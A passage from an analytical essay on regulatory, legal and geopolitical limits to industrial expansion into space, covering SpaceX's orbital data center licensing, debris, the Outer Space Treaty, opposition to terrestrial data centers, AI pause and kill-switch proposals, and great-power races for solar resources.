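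Some of that opposition would come from people who live near the launch sites. Boosters and ships land separately, so 5,000 flights a year would mean about 14 launches and 28 landings a day. Clubic reports that residents near Starbase have already sued SpaceX over the effects of its launches on their lives. Flights also close airspace. For Starship's ninth test, for example, the FAA had to close some over the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos Islands. Local politics is unlikely to hinder launches at Starbase itself because, as the AI policy writer Leicht points out, it is now a company town with a SpaceX executive as mayor.

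### Satellite licenses and debris

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took ten months to license Starmind. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC (2026) gave the public until 6 March to comment. It received more than 1,500 comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). The American Astronomical Society, Viasat and Amazon's satellite business asked the agency to reject the application. SpaceX (2026) argued that the FCC didn't need to study the environmental effects, because the roles of the FAA, NASA and the military made another review redundant.

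An earlier SpaceX application, filed in 2020 to launch nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites, has taken much longer. In January 2026 the FCC put off a decision on 14,988 of them, all meant for orbits above 600 kilometers (SatNews, 2026).

The Starmind license doesn't fully settle the use of high orbits either. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that the license covers only backup radio links and control signals, since the satellites will mainly communicate by laser. SpaceX must submit more documents before it can go beyond the debris plans that the FCC has accepted, and concerns remain about satellites above 600 kilometers. Canales found that SpaceX plans to put nearly all its Starmind satellites that high, so the FCC could still slow down most of the fleet.

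The FCC has good reason to worry about debris. A collision makes fragments that can cause more collisions, and a long enough chain, known as Kessler syndrome, could make some orbits unusable. So far, Forethought counts no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 Starlink satellite-years, although the fleet makes more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year. Forethought also argues that the risk to each satellite doesn't grow with the size of the fleet. This is true for debris already in orbit, but satellites can also hit each other. With 60 times as many satellites in the same orbits, about 3,600 times as many pairs could collide. One operator can steer its own satellites apart as long as they work, but if only 1% of a million satellites failed in orbit, 10,000 would be unable to steer.

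SpaceX has promised to test satellites in lower orbits before raising them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). These tests would catch satellites that arrive broken, but not those that fail later.

Satellites that burn up on schedule leave aluminum oxide in the upper atmosphere. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would leave 30 to 70 times as much as the large satellite fleets currently planned. If the oxide proved to harm the ozone layer, regulators might require operators to move old satellites to higher orbits instead, which would take more fuel.

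Rules on debris and reentry mainly affect activity in low Earth orbit, so a factory on the Moon would face them only while its cargo was on the way.

### What the treaties require

The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, is the main international law on space, and all the major space powers belong to it. Article II bars countries from claiming territory beyond Earth by occupation or any other means. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them. Countries are also liable for damage that objects they launch cause to others.

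The Outer Space Treaty allows private companies to operate in space, but a government must take responsibility for each one. The treaty doesn't specify how strict that government should be, so a company could in principle look for a lenient country, much as shipping firms register their vessels in Panama or Liberia.

The ban on national claims could discourage mining, because investors can't buy a plot on the Moon and have a court protect it. The treaty doesn't clearly settle whether a company owns the ore it digs up. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens and companies own what they mine, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws, according to 80,000 Hours. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have imposed stricter rules on resources, but none of the biggest space powers joined. A United Nations group is still working slowly on the question. Orbital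 data centers avoid the problem because they don't need land.

Planetary protection, the practice of keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds, comes from the ban on harmful contamination in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, turns that ban into guidelines, which space agencies generally follow although they aren't legally binding. A typical Mars lander may carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Human settlers could never meet such a standard, since each carries trillions of microbes. The guidelines require little more than paperwork for the Moon and most asteroids, where scientists don't expect to find life. They could therefore delay a town on Mars but would hardly affect the industrial projects that people who expect fast expansion have in mind.

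A country can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice. If a great power decided that its future depended on industry in space, the treaty could delay it by about a year.

### Opposition to building on Earth

On Earth, grid queues already hold up new data centers, and local opposition is growing quickly. One industry tracker estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted 75 more, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion in the following three months. The total for those six months was about $198 billion, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

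Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a ban. TechRadar reports that the governor of Texas paused construction of around 1,800 data centers until officials could check their effects on water, power and local communities.

At Forethought's price for grid-connected computing, $198 billion would pay for about five gigawatts. SpaceX would need ten years to launch that much capacity at 145 flights a year. Opposition on the ground gives companies a reason to want orbital computing, but launch limits would keep nearly all of them from switching for now.

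The dollar totals also overstate how much computing capacity has been blocked on Earth. They combine canceled projects with postponed ones, and a company that fails in one county can try another. Developers have also begun to sue. Hill County, Texas, dropped a one-year ban on data centers in rural areas after one sued.

Leicht thinks the pressure will eventually push much of the industry into orbit. A company can build satellites in a few factories and launch them on a regular schedule, but on the ground it has to fight for each data center separately and might lose. Moving abroad might not help for long, because opposition could spread to friendly countries, and hostile or unstable ones bring other risks. In orbit, companies would deal mainly with the FAA, the FCC and a handful of launch sites.

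Orbital computing depends on so few regulators that it could grow quickly while they favored it and stop abruptly if they didn't. A new FAA administrator can't stop a data center in Ohio, but stopping Starship would be much easier, so the current ease of licensing is weak evidence about the 2030s.

### Rules on AI

If governments adopted any of the 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, they would delay growth both on Earth and in space. A five-year pause before transformative AI would delay everything in the two-place model by five years, but once growth began, the seed would still take just as long to catch up with Earth. Such a pause is therefore not evidence that space expansion would stay slow *even with* transformative AI.

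A rule that slowed growth after transformative AI arrived would matter more, but its effect on space expansion is mixed. Shulman suggests that even people who favor fast growth might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month. Slower growth would mean Earth filled up later, which delays the main reason to leave, but space projects would also be competing with investments that return far less.

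Shulman also argued, in the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, that a pause would do more good after AI had shown spectacular abilities than before, and that an early voluntary pause might use up the chance to pause later. If governments followed his advice, the pause would come close to the start of the industrial boom.

Some rules on AI could also restrict activity in space. Leicht worries that nobody could physically shut down a satellite running a dangerous AI, because there is no power station to switch off and shooting it down would be drastic. He wants governments to require a remote shutdown system before companies put large amounts of computing in orbit. Members of Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, intended to let the government stop a dangerous AI system. If regulators refused to license satellites without remote shutdown, and engineers took years to build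 a version that governments trusted, caution about AI would slow orbital computing more than computing on the ground.

### The argument from havens

Shulman and Binder doubt that governments could hold back fast growth for long. Shulman points out that some places, such as Dubai and many Chinese cities, already build very quickly. Once robots could do the work, a government that allowed them might raise its people's income a hundredfold. If the United States refused, the United Arab Emirates could accept, and voters elsewhere would see how much richer people there had become. Countries that restricted growth would also fear military defeat. AI would help with permits by doing legal paperwork cheaply and advising officials.

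Binder argues that a ban would have to cover nearly every country. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build the factories in a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both gave them up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots, and each of those countries could become vastly richer within a few years by breaking the ban.

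Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that people who had become ten or a hundred times richer in a few years would have a lot to lose and might want to slow down. Better technology for monitoring agreements could make that possible. Shulman agreed that the world probably wouldn't grow as fast as possible, and that a deal between the great powers could slow growth significantly. But he doubted they would slow it drastically, partly because voters would learn that a little more growth could cure diseases that were killing people.

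He also said that politics would be far too slow for such an economy. With elections every four or five years, he said, it would be as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office because the next election wasn't due. Governments might be too slow to agree on restraint, or too slow to repeal old restrictions.

The haven argument shows that lasting restraint would be difficult, but it doesn't establish how unlikely it is. Shulman didn't commit to a probability, and said he would be happy to argue about whether the chance of a regulatory slowdown was 10% or 90%.

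### How long rich countries have held back

Nuclear power is the most common counterexample to the idea that a technology will spread once it works. US regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Germany got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Japan got a similar share before the Fukushima accident in 2011, then ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015. Worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity has fallen from more than 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%.

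Regulation explains only part of this. American utilities also stopped ordering reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, interest rates were high and construction ran far over budget. But some of the cost came from safety rules, and Shulman thinks those rules made nuclear power uncompetitive in most places, even though it was already much safer than fossil fuels.

Nuclear power had havens too. France built enough reactors to supply about two-thirds of its electricity, and China went from three reactors in 2000 to more than 55 by the end of 2024, but Germany still closed its plants. Shulman attributes this to the benefits being modest and mostly local. France couldn't sell its electricity to the whole world or make it ten times cheaper than coal power, and no country lost the Cold War for lack of civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons were different, and every great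 power built them.

Regulators have restricted supersonic passenger flight for even longer. The FAA banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over US land in 1973, and the rule was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly over the Atlantic, and only 14 entered airline service. It burned a lot of fuel and had few seats, so it would probably have struggled even without the ban. But the ban prevented anyone from finding out whether a better aircraft would be profitable on routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

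These cases suggest that a rich society can do without a feasible technology for 30 to 50 years if it has a substitute that is nearly as good. Coal and gas replaced reactors, and ordinary jets took about twice as long as Concorde. At the 2025 growth rate, the world economy would double only once or twice in that time. An automated economy could double 30 times in 30 years if it had room to grow, so a country that abstained for that long would give up far more than Germany did.

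### Havens for rockets

The argument from havens is weaker for space than for growth on Earth. While Earth still has room, a government that lets robots build on its own land can get nearly all of the gain. It would lose much less by forbidding orbital data centers, which save only 19% even in Forethought's best case. Early restrictions on space therefore resemble those on nuclear power, which lasted for decades. Once Earth was full, a country that stayed out of space would give up most of its future growth, leaving it closer to the position of a great power without nuclear weapons.

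Few countries could offer an alternative in the next several years. Starship is the only rocket close to the cost and capacity that large projects need. Forethought expects China's comparable rocket, the Long March 9, to fly between 2030 and 2033. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and its upper stage is not reusable. SpaceX can't avoid FAA licensing by moving abroad, because US law covers launches by American citizens anywhere in the world. Rocket Lab, an American company, needs FAA licenses for the rockets it launches from New Zealand.

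Regulators notice even small launches. In January 2018 the American startup Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission, and the agency fined it $900,000. A rich company might accept a fine that small, but the FCC could also have refused Swarm's later licenses.

The United States could therefore hold back heavy industry in space by itself for a few years, whereas slowing growth on Earth would take an agreement among all the great powers. But its current policy is to speed up launches, and a government that feared losing its lead to China would have a strong reason to continue. Forethought estimates that competitors are three to five years behind, and they might catch up sooner if AI could design and build rockets.

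An agreement to limit launches would be easier to check than one to limit AI, because nobody can hide a large rocket taking off. Checking its cargo would be harder. Inspectors who counted only launches would easily notice a million data centers going up but could miss a seed that fit on two flights.

Limits on Earth could also send industry into space sooner. If most countries refused to host the robots, a small country that accepted them would run out of land after a few doublings, while the planet still had plenty. It would then need to build at sea, persuade its neighbors, or pay for launches. For example, covering all of the United Arab Emirates, about 84,000 square kilometers, with Binder's solar panels would produce about 3.3 terawatts, less than a fifth of what humanity uses now.

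Launch permits apply only to what leaves Earth. Once a seed could make all its own parts, it would need no more launches, and the government responsible for it under the Outer Space Treaty would have to supervise it from millions of kilometers away.

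## Rivalry as a reason to go early

The hurdle rate deters investors who want income, but it matters much less to a government or company that wants power over its rivals, or fears their power over it, and expects whoever reaches space first to keep most of what is there.

### Unclaimed resources

In an August 2025 post for Forethought that he calls speculative, Tom Davidson argued that a country could dominate all the others without attacking anyone by capturing more of the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured even a small part of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

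Davidson thinks the argument depends on whether a modest lead on Earth would turn into a much larger share of space. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the danger and competed hard. If it got more than 90%, it would become dominant. He finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent even if its share of space only matched its share of world output. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output. Once technology reaches its limits, the other countries can copy it and catch up. But if the leader has already taken 90% of the solar system, copying its technology won't close the gap.

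Whether a head start is enough depends mostly on how fast off-world industry doubles. Suppose two countries send equal seeds at different times, the seeds double at the same rate, and each country keeps whatever it reaches first. The table shows the earlier country's share once everything has been claimed.

| Head start | Doubles every month | Every eight months | Every year | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
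| Six months | 98% | 63% | 59% | 52% |
| One year | over 99.9% | 74% | 67% | 53% |
| Two years | over 99.9% | 89% | 80% | 57% |
| Five years | over 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 67% |

A country with 60% of world output could also send a larger seed. If the seeds were proportional to output, it would need a head start of only 2.6 doublings to finish with 90%. That is less than three months if industry doubles every month, but 13 years if it doubles every five years.

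### Three stages of competition

Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks a contest over a Dyson swarm could begin within 5 to 20 years. He divides competition for control of the long-term future into three stages. Someone might win on Earth, through the most powerful AI or through self-copying machines. If nobody does, someone might win the solar system by controlling a Dyson swarm, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving for the stars. If nobody wins there either, the competition moves to other stars. Stone guesses that Earth will settle about 70% of the outcome and the solar system about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the last stage.

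He thinks a head start in the solar system would be hard to match because collectors supply the power to make more collectors. In his version of the Mercury model, the first collectors grow about 80-fold in four years. If one country spent $500 million to start, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

The comparison leaves out growth on Earth. If capital on Earth doubled every eight months, about as fast as the collectors, $500 million invested there would grow to $32 billion after four years. Even without any growth, $40 billion is only about 30% of what governments spent on space in 2025.

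Stone also mentions a stronger argument, that the rival might be unable to build and launch so much equipment in time. In the two-place model, the first seed starts with 6 gigawatts and doubles every year, and the world's rockets can launch about 900,000 tonnes a year. If a rival used all of them to send machines to the Moon, it could add about 22 gigawatts of industry a year, which would also double every year. It could eventually catch up only if it started within about two and a half years of the first seed. A fleet ten times larger would extend this window by just over three years. If the seeds doubled every month, a rival with the original fleet could not catch up.

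The leader might also block its rivals' sunlight by placing collectors closer to the Sun. Rivals could place theirs closer still, until the heat became too expensive to remove or the collectors melted. Stone expects the country with the best design to win such a race, and that would not necessarily be the country that started first.

### Whether Earth's growth settles it first

Davidson himself raised the main objection in the discussion under Stone's post. He guessed that there is room for so many orders of magnitude of growth on Earth that one country could gain a decisive lead without going to space, though he said he might be wrong. Another reader argued that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too. In that case, the reader said, everyone with the technology would race to grow as fast as possible, and nobody would accept a delay of even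 a year because it would be decisive.

Earth's energy ceiling is only about two and a half orders of magnitude above today's use, but in Davidson's simplest case that is enough. He assumes that each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its own output, because more output pays for more AI and robots. A country's output at time t is then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Larger countries grow faster, so they pull away. The table applies this equation to two blocs that neither trade nor copy each other.

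| Leader's starting share | World output when the leader has 90% | World output when the leader has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 111 times today's | 1,240 times |
| 55% | 22 times | 245 times |
| 60% | 11 times | 119 times |
| 75% | 3.3 times | 37 times |

If energy use grew in proportion to output, growth on Earth would reach its limit at about 340 times today's output. By then, even a bloc that started with 51% of output would have more than 96%, so it would have won the contest and could expand into space without hurrying.

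This result depends on accelerating growth. If all economies doubled once a year, their shares would never change. The United States also has only about a quarter of world output, so it would need a large lead in AI, or allies, to pass 50%.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, and foreign factories would then build most of the self-copying robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales. Davidson thinks an alliance might block them to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might do so after seizing power in a coup.

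Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, simulated competition between a leader and a follower 4,000 times, drawing uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. The gap between them tended to close in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, and 96% of those runs involved AI that sped up its own improvement. When AI did so, the follower could do little once the leader was five times richer. Even strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap only 12% of the time, compared with 93% when AI did not speed up its own improvement. These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities.

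The runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. If Earth's industry doubled every year, it would reach its energy ceiling in 8.4 years, so competition for space could begin before anyone had won on Earth. At 30% growth a year, reaching the ceiling would take 22 years, and the contest would more likely be settled on Earth first. Stone's stage therefore matters most if growth is fast but rivals can copy each other well enough to stay close.

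Stone also thinks a country that was losing on Earth could overtake the leader by putting its resources into space instead. The country would need a very large investment, existing mines and factories in space, or rivals too busy fighting for survival to respond. The leader would have less reason to take this gamble.

### Hiding and holding a claim

Stone suggests that a first mover could pose as an asteroid mining company for years. Its collectors would be only millimeters thick and almost invisible from Earth when edge-on, and it could also work on the far side of the Sun. He gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could keep up this disguise, and even then not for long. One reader replied that today's technology is as far from a self-copying space factory as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern battery plant. Closing that gap quickly would take a program larger than Apollo, which nobody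 could keep secret.

A working factory would also give off heat. An industry using 6 gigawatts would radiate about as much as a two-kilometer asteroid at room temperature, and astronomers routinely find much smaller asteroids.

A rival that noticed in time could send its own seed or attack the first one. After ten annual doublings, the 6-gigawatt seed would still have only a thousandth as much power as Earth's industry. Another reader pointed out that a cheap projectile could easily destroy thin, wide structures, and expected Earth to win such a conflict until the swarm was much larger. Stone accepts that a far more intelligent AI on Earth could beat a Dyson swarm. A country that expected to lose its seed this way would gain little by leaving early, unless it could also deter an attack on Earth.

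### SpaceX's reason to accept losses

Forethought thinks SpaceX might reasonably invest in orbital data centers before they are profitable. Once Starship is fully reusable, SpaceX will probably be the only cheap heavy launcher for several years. It could use that time to prove the design, build up suppliers and secure the best orbits, so that later competitors would face an established business.

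The strategy would be expensive. Elon Musk expects SpaceX to be launching one gigawatt of computing satellites a year, or about 4,500 satellites, by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *SpaceX could launch $19 billion in chips annually*. By Forethought's estimates, a gigawatt in orbit would cost $10.6 billion more than one on the grid at a launch cost of $250 per kilogram. SpaceX would lose nearly as much each year as its connectivity business took in during 2025. At 100 gigawatts a year, the loss would exceed $1 trillion.

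Much of SpaceX's lead would also be temporary. If satellites last five years, a competitor that arrives five years late can compete to replace the whole fleet, though SpaceX's advantages in suppliers, experience and orbits would last longer. Competitors are already preparing. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin applied in March 2026 to launch up to 51,600 computing satellites, which would also provide regular launches for its own rocket.

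Lenders are less enthusiastic about orbital data centers because they usually accept AI chips as collateral and can't repossess a chip from a satellite. Báo Mới's *SpaceX và tham vọng trung tâm dữ liệu vũ trụ* cites a Financial Times report that lenders in a $40 billion deal to finance SpaceX's chips asked the company not to send any to orbit. It is unclear whether SpaceX agreed. Musk has meanwhile moved engineers from the rocket team to help build data centers on the ground, where they are working on turbine blades for generators. So far, the chance to dominate orbital computing has not outweighed the returns available on Earth.

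In theory, a company could go much further. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He would bet against doubling that fast right after AGI, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

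### What happened after Apollo

In May 1961, just after the Soviet Union put the first person in orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing. The United States then had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. NASA's budget rose to more than 4% of federal spending in 1966, and astronauts landed in July 1969. A commercial project with the same technology would have been much slower, because there was nothing to sell.

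The United States began winding down Apollo before it had won the race to the Moon. NASA stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in August 1968, later canceled three planned landings, and made its last landing in December 1972. Nobody has walked on the Moon since, and the program left no base or industry there that could grow.

Apollo is strong evidence that rivalry can lead governments to fund an early visit, but weaker evidence that interest always fades afterwards. Kennedy's goal was to land a man and bring him home, so one success was enough. A contest over energy would have no such end point, because the winner would gain more the longer it stayed. Military satellites such as spy satellites and GPS are a closer comparison. They came out of the Cold War, and governments kept paying for them after it ended because they were still useful.

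### Attacks and debris

80,000 Hours warns that competition in space could lead to an arms race in anti-satellite weapons or raise the risk of war between great powers. Forethought concludes that data centers in orbit would be harder to steal from than those on the ground but easier to destroy. A government that depended on them for its most important AI would be taking a serious risk.

Shooting down a large fleet one satellite at a time would be a poor use of money, since each weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a typical satellite only a few million. Computing satellites would be more tempting targets, since one with 220 kilowatts of computing would cost roughly $8 million to $11 million at Forethought's prices. A reckless attacker could also threaten many satellites at once by releasing debris or exploding a nuclear weapon in their orbits. The United States promised in 2022 to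 stop testing missiles that destroy satellites from the ground, but international talks on such weapons have made little progress.

Fox (2026), in *An Opportunity of Global Significance for the US Space Force*, fears that debris from a first space war could close low Earth orbit and every orbit above it. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) accepts that satellites could become very expensive to operate but doubts that debris would trap anyone on Earth, because a departing rocket crosses the dangerous region in minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. The note estimates one fatal collision per two million departures today. In a pessimistic scenario after a runaway chain of accidental collisions, each departure would have about a 78% chance of success, so countries would need about 28% more launches.

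An attacker could make departure much harder by launching millimeter-sized pellets. By the note's formula, about 59,000 tonnes would cause an average of ten collisions per departure, and only about one rocket in 22,000 would get through. (The note gives about 6,000 tonnes because it converts 580 million kilograms to 58,000 tonnes instead of 580,000.) The attacker would need nearly 400 Starship flights, which its rivals would see and could interrupt. The estimate also assumes that every pellet destroys the rocket it hits, and shields could prevent much of the damage.

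Fear of attack is therefore a better reason to expect slow growth in low Earth orbit than on the Moon or the asteroids. It might lead a government to move its industry farther out, where debris around Earth could not reach it.

### Agreements to wait

Governments could also agree not to race. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggests several ways in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, including a ban on using certain amounts of off-world resources and a requirement to get other countries' approval first. The rules could expire after a fixed period, so governments wouldn't have to settle the question permanently. Similarly, the countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, signed temporary agreements and negotiated permanent ones later.

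MacAskill thinks American and Chinese leaders might both want restraint, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power. Each would be tempted to cheat, but each could probably catch the other and respond, and cooperation is easier when the same parties face the same choice repeatedly. This works only if there is time to respond. A rival might have two and a half years if seeds doubled every year, but no time if they doubled every month.

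He also suggests an agreement that would take effect only when the space economy was 1% as large as Earth's. Countries might find it easier to sign because it wouldn't restrict them yet, but the threshold may be reached too late. In the two-place model, off-world industry goes from 1% to half of the total in 6.6 doublings, and by then the seed might not need anything from Earth. A rule that applied to the first self-copying machines would be harder to define but would leave more time.

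Antarctica gives some reason to hope that rivals can agree to hold back. In 1959, during the Cold War, countries agreed to freeze their territorial claims there, and they have since banned mining. But no country has had much to gain by breaking those rules. MacAskill notes that governments don't seriously discuss rules for large-scale expansion into space, presumably because they think such expansion is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years.

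### What a race would speed up

Rivalry could easily lead governments to send the first industrial machines off Earth sooner. A government could afford a small lunar seed, and one worried about a rival would not care how soon it recovered the money. Two such governments might send seeds early in a boom, or before one began.

A self-sustaining economy is harder to speed up. Money can pay for more designs and trials, but a seed that copies itself once a year still takes 20 years to double 20 times.

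Sending the seed earlier would save relatively little time. Suppose the economy doubles every year and rival governments use half of the world's launches to send a seed after 3.4 years, five years before Earth fills up. If the rocket fleet had grown with the economy, it could land about 3,600 tonnes on the Moon, enough for a 360-megawatt seed. By the time Earth was full, the seed would have grown to about 12 gigawatts, twice the size of the seed in the two-place model. Off-world industry would then match Earth's only a year sooner. Building ten times as many rockets would save another 3.3 years.

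Rivals would probably save more time by starting trials early. If development took five years and nobody began until Earth was full, off-world industry would match Earth's after about 33 years. Early trials, an early seed and ten times as many rockets would cut that to about 24 years. Off-world industry would still make up less than 1% of all industry until about year 17.
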